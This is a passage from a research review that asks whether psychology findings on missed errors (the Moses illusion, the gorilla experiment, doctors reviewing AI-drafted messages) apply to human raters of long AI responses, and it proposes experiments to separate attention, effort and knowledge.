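The second-language teachers seemed to skim the essay and then go back over it, while the composition teachers read more steadily from beginning to end. The two groups' scores did not differ statistically significantly, so people can read an essay in different ways without clearly disagreeing about its quality.

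Both groups had the same rubric and essay, so the wording of the instructions can't explain the differences. Eckstein and colleagues attribute them to the teachers' disciplines. Experience may also have contributed, since the second-language teachers had taught for four to sixteen years and the composition teachers for an average of three. The statistical tests counted each teacher's reading of each phrase as a separate observation, so one or two unusual readers could have strongly influenced the results.

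Teachers who skipped an error on the first reading did not necessarily miss it. The second-language teachers returned to the errors more often, and the groups did not differ significantly in the total time they spent on them. Teachers who see the same kinds of error every day may also recognise them quickly.

The teachers' own accounts were not a reliable record of what they had noticed. The second-language teachers said they had concentrated most on grammar, but they had spent 41% of their time on the rhetorical phrases and only 24% on the grammatical errors. Some also described types of error that the essay did not contain.

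## Do laboratory findings carry over to long, open-ended text?

The clearest evidence that an instruction can change what people notice comes from experiments in which people watched a film of a ball game or shapes moving across a screen. Rating a long response differs from those tasks in several ways, most of which should weaken the effect.

### What changes when people read instead of watch

Viewers of the gorilla film could not rewind it, whereas raters can reread a text and notice a false sentence they missed the first time. Rereading should weaken the effect, but the raters in PreferRead often didn't do it.

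The people counting passes also had to keep up with the players, which left them no time for anything else. A rater works at her own pace, which should weaken the effect too. But she still has to follow two explanations and remember several criteria, and if she is paid a fixed sum for each pair, she has a reason to hurry.

Psychologists can usually surprise each person only once, because afterwards people expect a trick. Raters judge dozens or hundreds of responses and soon learn that language models make mistakes, so an error shouldn't surprise them. But if nearly all the responses they see are sound, they may learn to stop checking.

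Anyone who sees a gorilla recognizes it, but a rater has to know the century rule to recognize that "1900" is wrong. Because raters need this knowledge, they miss more errors, and the wording of the instruction matters less. A high rate of missed errors therefore doesn't by itself show that raters were paying attention to something else.

Instructions could matter more when people rate text than they did in the gorilla experiment. Unlike a gorilla among basketball players, a false sentence looks like the true ones around it. Its appearance won't draw the attention of a rater who isn't checking facts, so she may depend more on her instructions to know what to examine.

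### How many animals did Moses take on the ark?

Most people who are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is closer to a rater's task than the gorilla experiment is, because people have to compare a written claim with what they know.

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that they warned people that some questions might be impossible to answer. People who had the relevant knowledge still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into true-or-false statements that began with the wrong name, people accepted 26.5% of them as true.

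The illusion works only when the wrong name is plausible. It disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon. Calling 1900 a leap year is more like the Moses error, because 1900 is divisible by four, as leap years are. Raters would probably notice much sooner if a response called 1901 a leap year.

The usual explanation is that people compare a question with their memory only until enough of it fits. Here, the animals, the ark and a man from the Bible all fit, so people answer "two". *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit that are evidence against two simpler explanations.

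When people read the questions one word at a time, they spent, if anything, longer on the wrong name when they missed the error than when they caught it, so skipping over the name doesn't seem to explain why they missed it. People told to ignore errors were also faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to report them. We would expect the opposite if people noticed the error and politely answered the question they thought the researcher meant.

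### Pointing to the error

A table in Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis, summarises two decades of such experiments. In several of them, researchers changed the instruction or drew attention to the wrong word:

| What the researchers compared | Errors missed |
|---|---:|
| Instruction stressing accuracy, or balancing accuracy and speed | 18.3%, 32.9% |
| "It was Moses who took…", or the same emphasis on another part of the sentence | 9.2%, 34.1% |
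| Underlining and capitals for the wrong word, or for another word | 13.5%, 31.7% |
| Earlier question about how the right and wrong terms differ, or about something irrelevant | 30%, 42% |

The first comparison is the most relevant to raters, because the instruction didn't reveal where the error was. In the other three, the researchers in effect pointed to it. A developer can underline "1900" for raters only if she already knows it is wrong, and then she has little need for them to find the error.

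Even the first comparison differs slightly from adding accuracy to a rubric. Both groups were already judging whether each question was accurately phrased, so the instruction affected how carefully they checked rather than what they checked for. Büttner's table also omits how often they objected to questions that had nothing wrong with them.

Kamas and colleagues show why such false alarms matter. Before answering the questions, their participants studied the correct facts, sometimes with one word in capitals:

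| Word in capitals during study | Errors missed | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NOAH | 24% | 75% | 4% |
| TWO | 33% | 63% | 3% |
| None | 29% | 70% | 3% |

People caught more errors after studying "NOAH" than after studying sentences with no capitals, but they also raised slightly more false alarms. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these averages, is about 2.4 in both cases. Kamas and colleagues used a different measure of sensitivity and also found no significant difference. They concluded that the capitals had made people more willing to call a question faulty but no better at telling which ones were. The study had only 27 people and very few false alarms, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

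In one later experiment, the capitals appeared in the question itself and the instructions didn't mention them. According to Büttner's table, people got better at telling faulty questions from sound ones, and they also became more inclined to object. Emphasis can apparently help people detect errors, but less than the drop in misses suggests.

Another of their experiments tested whether having to answer the questions makes errors harder to spot. People who only had to say whether each question was faulty caught 62% of the errors, while those who also had to answer the sound ones caught 40%. Büttner again attributes at least some of the gap to the first group's greater readiness to object. Still, the result suggests that a rater who has to follow an explanation and judge its tone might catch fewer errors than one who only checks facts.

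### When readers know better and have money at stake

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether ignorance or lack of effort could explain the illusion. Their participants answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and could always choose an option for questions that had no answer. After a few questions, participants would hardly have been surprised by a faulty one. Yet in each of the first two experiments, they answered about half of the faulty questions as if they were valid.

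In the second experiment, 200 people recruited online also answered direct questions at the end, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. They got 73% of these right. Leaving out the faulty questions for which a person didn't know the correct term lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

Reminding people of the relevant facts doesn't seem to help much either. Reder and Kusbit had people study them first, which made them faster and more accurate in answering ordinary questions but no better at detecting faulty ones. In Kamas and colleagues' first experiment, participants missed errors like the one about Moses shortly after reading that Noah took the animals onto the ark.

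However, these experiments mostly used common knowledge, and raters often judge claims about less familiar subjects. Suppose that only 40% of raters know the century rule, and that stressing accuracy reduces misses among them from 33% to 18%, as it did in the Dutch experiment in the first row of Büttner's comparisons. The share of all raters who notice the error would then rise only from about 27% to 33%. A researcher would need more than 900 raters per group to detect the effect reliably, compared with about 140 if everyone knew the rule.

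To test the effect of effort, Speckmann and Unkelbach let some students in their last two experiments gain or lose 30 cents on each question, up to a total of €12. Across both experiments, these students fell for an average of 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions, while students without a bonus fell for 8.9. The students with a bonus also chose "don't know" slightly more often, and they didn't get more answers right overall.

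Speckmann and Unkelbach conclude that people are mostly unable, rather than unwilling, to avoid the illusion. But money only gives people a reason to do well, and they may not know what to do differently. A rater offered a bonus might reread the sentence about 1900 and still find that it fits what she vaguely remembers about leap years. Asking her to recall the rule before she reads the response might help more than paying her to be careful.

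### Burying the survivors

Most Moses experiments use single sentences, but Büttner's table includes a few with slightly longer texts. Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. In one version of the question, 80% noticed the problem when the accident was a bicycle crash, but only 26% did when it was a plane crash. People know that survivors aren't buried, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why so many missed the problem. Burial presumably fits their idea of a plane crash well enough that they don't examine the rest of the question.

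Errors may be harder to notice in a long response than in a single sentence, because long responses contain plenty of relevant detail. In another of their experiments, people read a sentence about a plane crash with many survivors and then a question about where to bury the survivors. Detection of this anomaly fell from 76% to 49% when the scenario included information relevant to choosing a burial place. But everyone noticed the anomaly when the researchers worded the text to focus on it.

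Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short factual paragraphs. Participants found between 69% and 80% of it, depending on where it was in the sentence. People can therefore catch most errors in a short paragraph when asked to look for them, at least when the errors concern things they know. No group read the same paragraphs for another purpose, so the study can't show how much the instruction helped.

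### Twenty doctors and eighteen drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task much closer to rating AI responses. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review replies to patients that an AI system had drafted, and to edit them where necessary. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the 18 drafts contained serious errors:

- The name of a medicine had a typing error.
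- Advice about COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- A reply failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A reply about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, treated the illness as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors changed something else in the draft but left the error in place, which means they hadn't just approved it without reading.

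Lack of knowledge might explain why doctors missed the outdated vaccine advice, but it is less likely to explain why only five flagged the signs of ketoacidosis. Biro and colleagues suggest the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. Raters who mostly see good responses might relax in the same way.

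All the doctors had the same task, so the study can't show whether different instructions would have helped. It also measured corrections, so a doctor who noticed a problem but thought it too minor to fix would count as having missed it. That seems unlikely for a possible blood clot but more plausible for a misspelled medicine.

Two of the errors were largely omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each, although omissions could be harder to notice because there is no false word to look at. This comparison is very rough because it is based on 20 doctors and four faulty drafts.

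Fox and colleagues found a much larger difference when language models checked notes of medical consultations. The models scored a faulty note lower than a correct one in 79% to 94% of cases when the faulty note contained added or altered information, but in only 50% to 63% when information was missing. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instruction mainly changed how many notes the models flagged, much as capital letters changed people's readiness to object in Kamas and colleagues' first experiment.

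The models did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. A rubric for people could likewise list the facts a good response should include, instead of asking whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues didn't test this on people, who may miss omissions for different reasons.

### How much should carry over?

The Moses illusion is good evidence that the failures in laboratory experiments don't depend on brief displays or a single surprise. Readers miss errors in plain view even when they have been warned and have the knowledge to spot them, and the doctors missed dangerous errors in realistic messages. Readers' goals also influence which sentences they spend time on, as shown by the experiments that asked people to read as a burglar or a home buyer.

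Theory also gives a reason to expect instructions to matter. *Good enough processing*, a review of research on how people understand sentences, describes the idea that people usually interpret text superficially unless the task requires more. If this is right, asking raters which response is more accurate should make them examine claims they would otherwise let pass. The Dutch experiment that stressed accuracy fits this prediction.

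The best argument against the findings carrying over is that missing the gorilla and missing the error about Moses are different kinds of failure. People who missed the gorilla were attending to something else, so a different instruction could direct their attention to it. People miss the error about Moses even though they have read his name, because they are already thinking about the ark. Likewise, a rater might attend to the sentence about 1900 because her rubric mentions accuracy, and still accept it.

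Raters may also miss many errors for reasons other than misdirected attention. A rater may stop reading before reaching the error, may not know the relevant fact, or may have too little time to look it up. Any of these could explain why Hosking and colleagues' raters seem to have missed most factual errors even when told to check for them.

For factual errors, the argument that little of the laboratory effect carries over seems the stronger one. An instruction can probably get some raters to check more carefully, but it won't help those who lack the knowledge to spot an error, and it may not help everyone who has it. The argument is less convincing for condescending remarks, which most raters would recognise without special knowledge if they were thinking about tone. Instructions may therefore affect whether raters notice problems of tone more than whether they notice false claims, but none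 of these studies tested that.

### Attention, effort or knowledge?

To distinguish the explanations, a researcher could plant two faults in the same response: the false claim about 1900 and a condescending remark. Some raters would judge which response is more accurate, and others which has the better tone. Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions about both faults. The researcher could also offer some raters a bonus, and teach some of them the century rule beforehand. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

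| Main reason for missing faults | Asking about accuracy instead of tone | Paying for careful work | Teaching the century rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention is on something else | More raters notice the date, fewer notice the remark | Little change | Little change |
| Too little effort | Little change | More raters notice both | Little change |
| Lack of knowledge | Little change for either fault | Little change unless raters look things up | More raters notice the date, with no change for the remark |

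The first column of predictions is the most useful for studying wording. If asking about accuracy helps raters notice the date but makes them miss the remark more often, the instruction has probably redirected their attention. If it helps them notice both, it may just have made them read more carefully. A researcher who planted only the false date couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

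Teaching raters the rule could also reveal the purpose of the experiment. To prevent this, the researcher could hide the rule among a dozen other facts and give the remaining raters a similar list without it. If raters who have just learned the rule still miss the error, lack of knowledge can't be the reason, unless they have already forgotten the rule.

Eye tracking could help show whether raters who don't report an error noticed it. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026) had people read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication" and asked after each one disappeared, "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" Most of the other sentences came with ordinary comprehension questions, so people had less reason to proofread.

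People accepted the faulty sentences more often than not. Their reading had usually been clearly disrupted when they rejected a sentence, but they read the faulty sentences they accepted almost as easily as correct ones. The small difference was no greater than the researchers would expect from how predictable the verb was. This suggests that people who accepted a faulty sentence had missed the error, rather than noticed it and not reported it.

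Researchers could look for the same pattern in how raters read the sentence about 1900. If raters who don't report the error read the sentence just as others read a true version, they probably never noticed the error. If they slow down or go back as much as raters who do report it, some of them may have had doubts they didn't mention.

This method may work less well for false facts than for faulty grammar, because people in Reder and Kusbit's experiment read the wrong name more slowly when they missed the error. It also can't distinguish misdirected attention from ignorance unless the researcher compares raters who know the century rule with those who don't.
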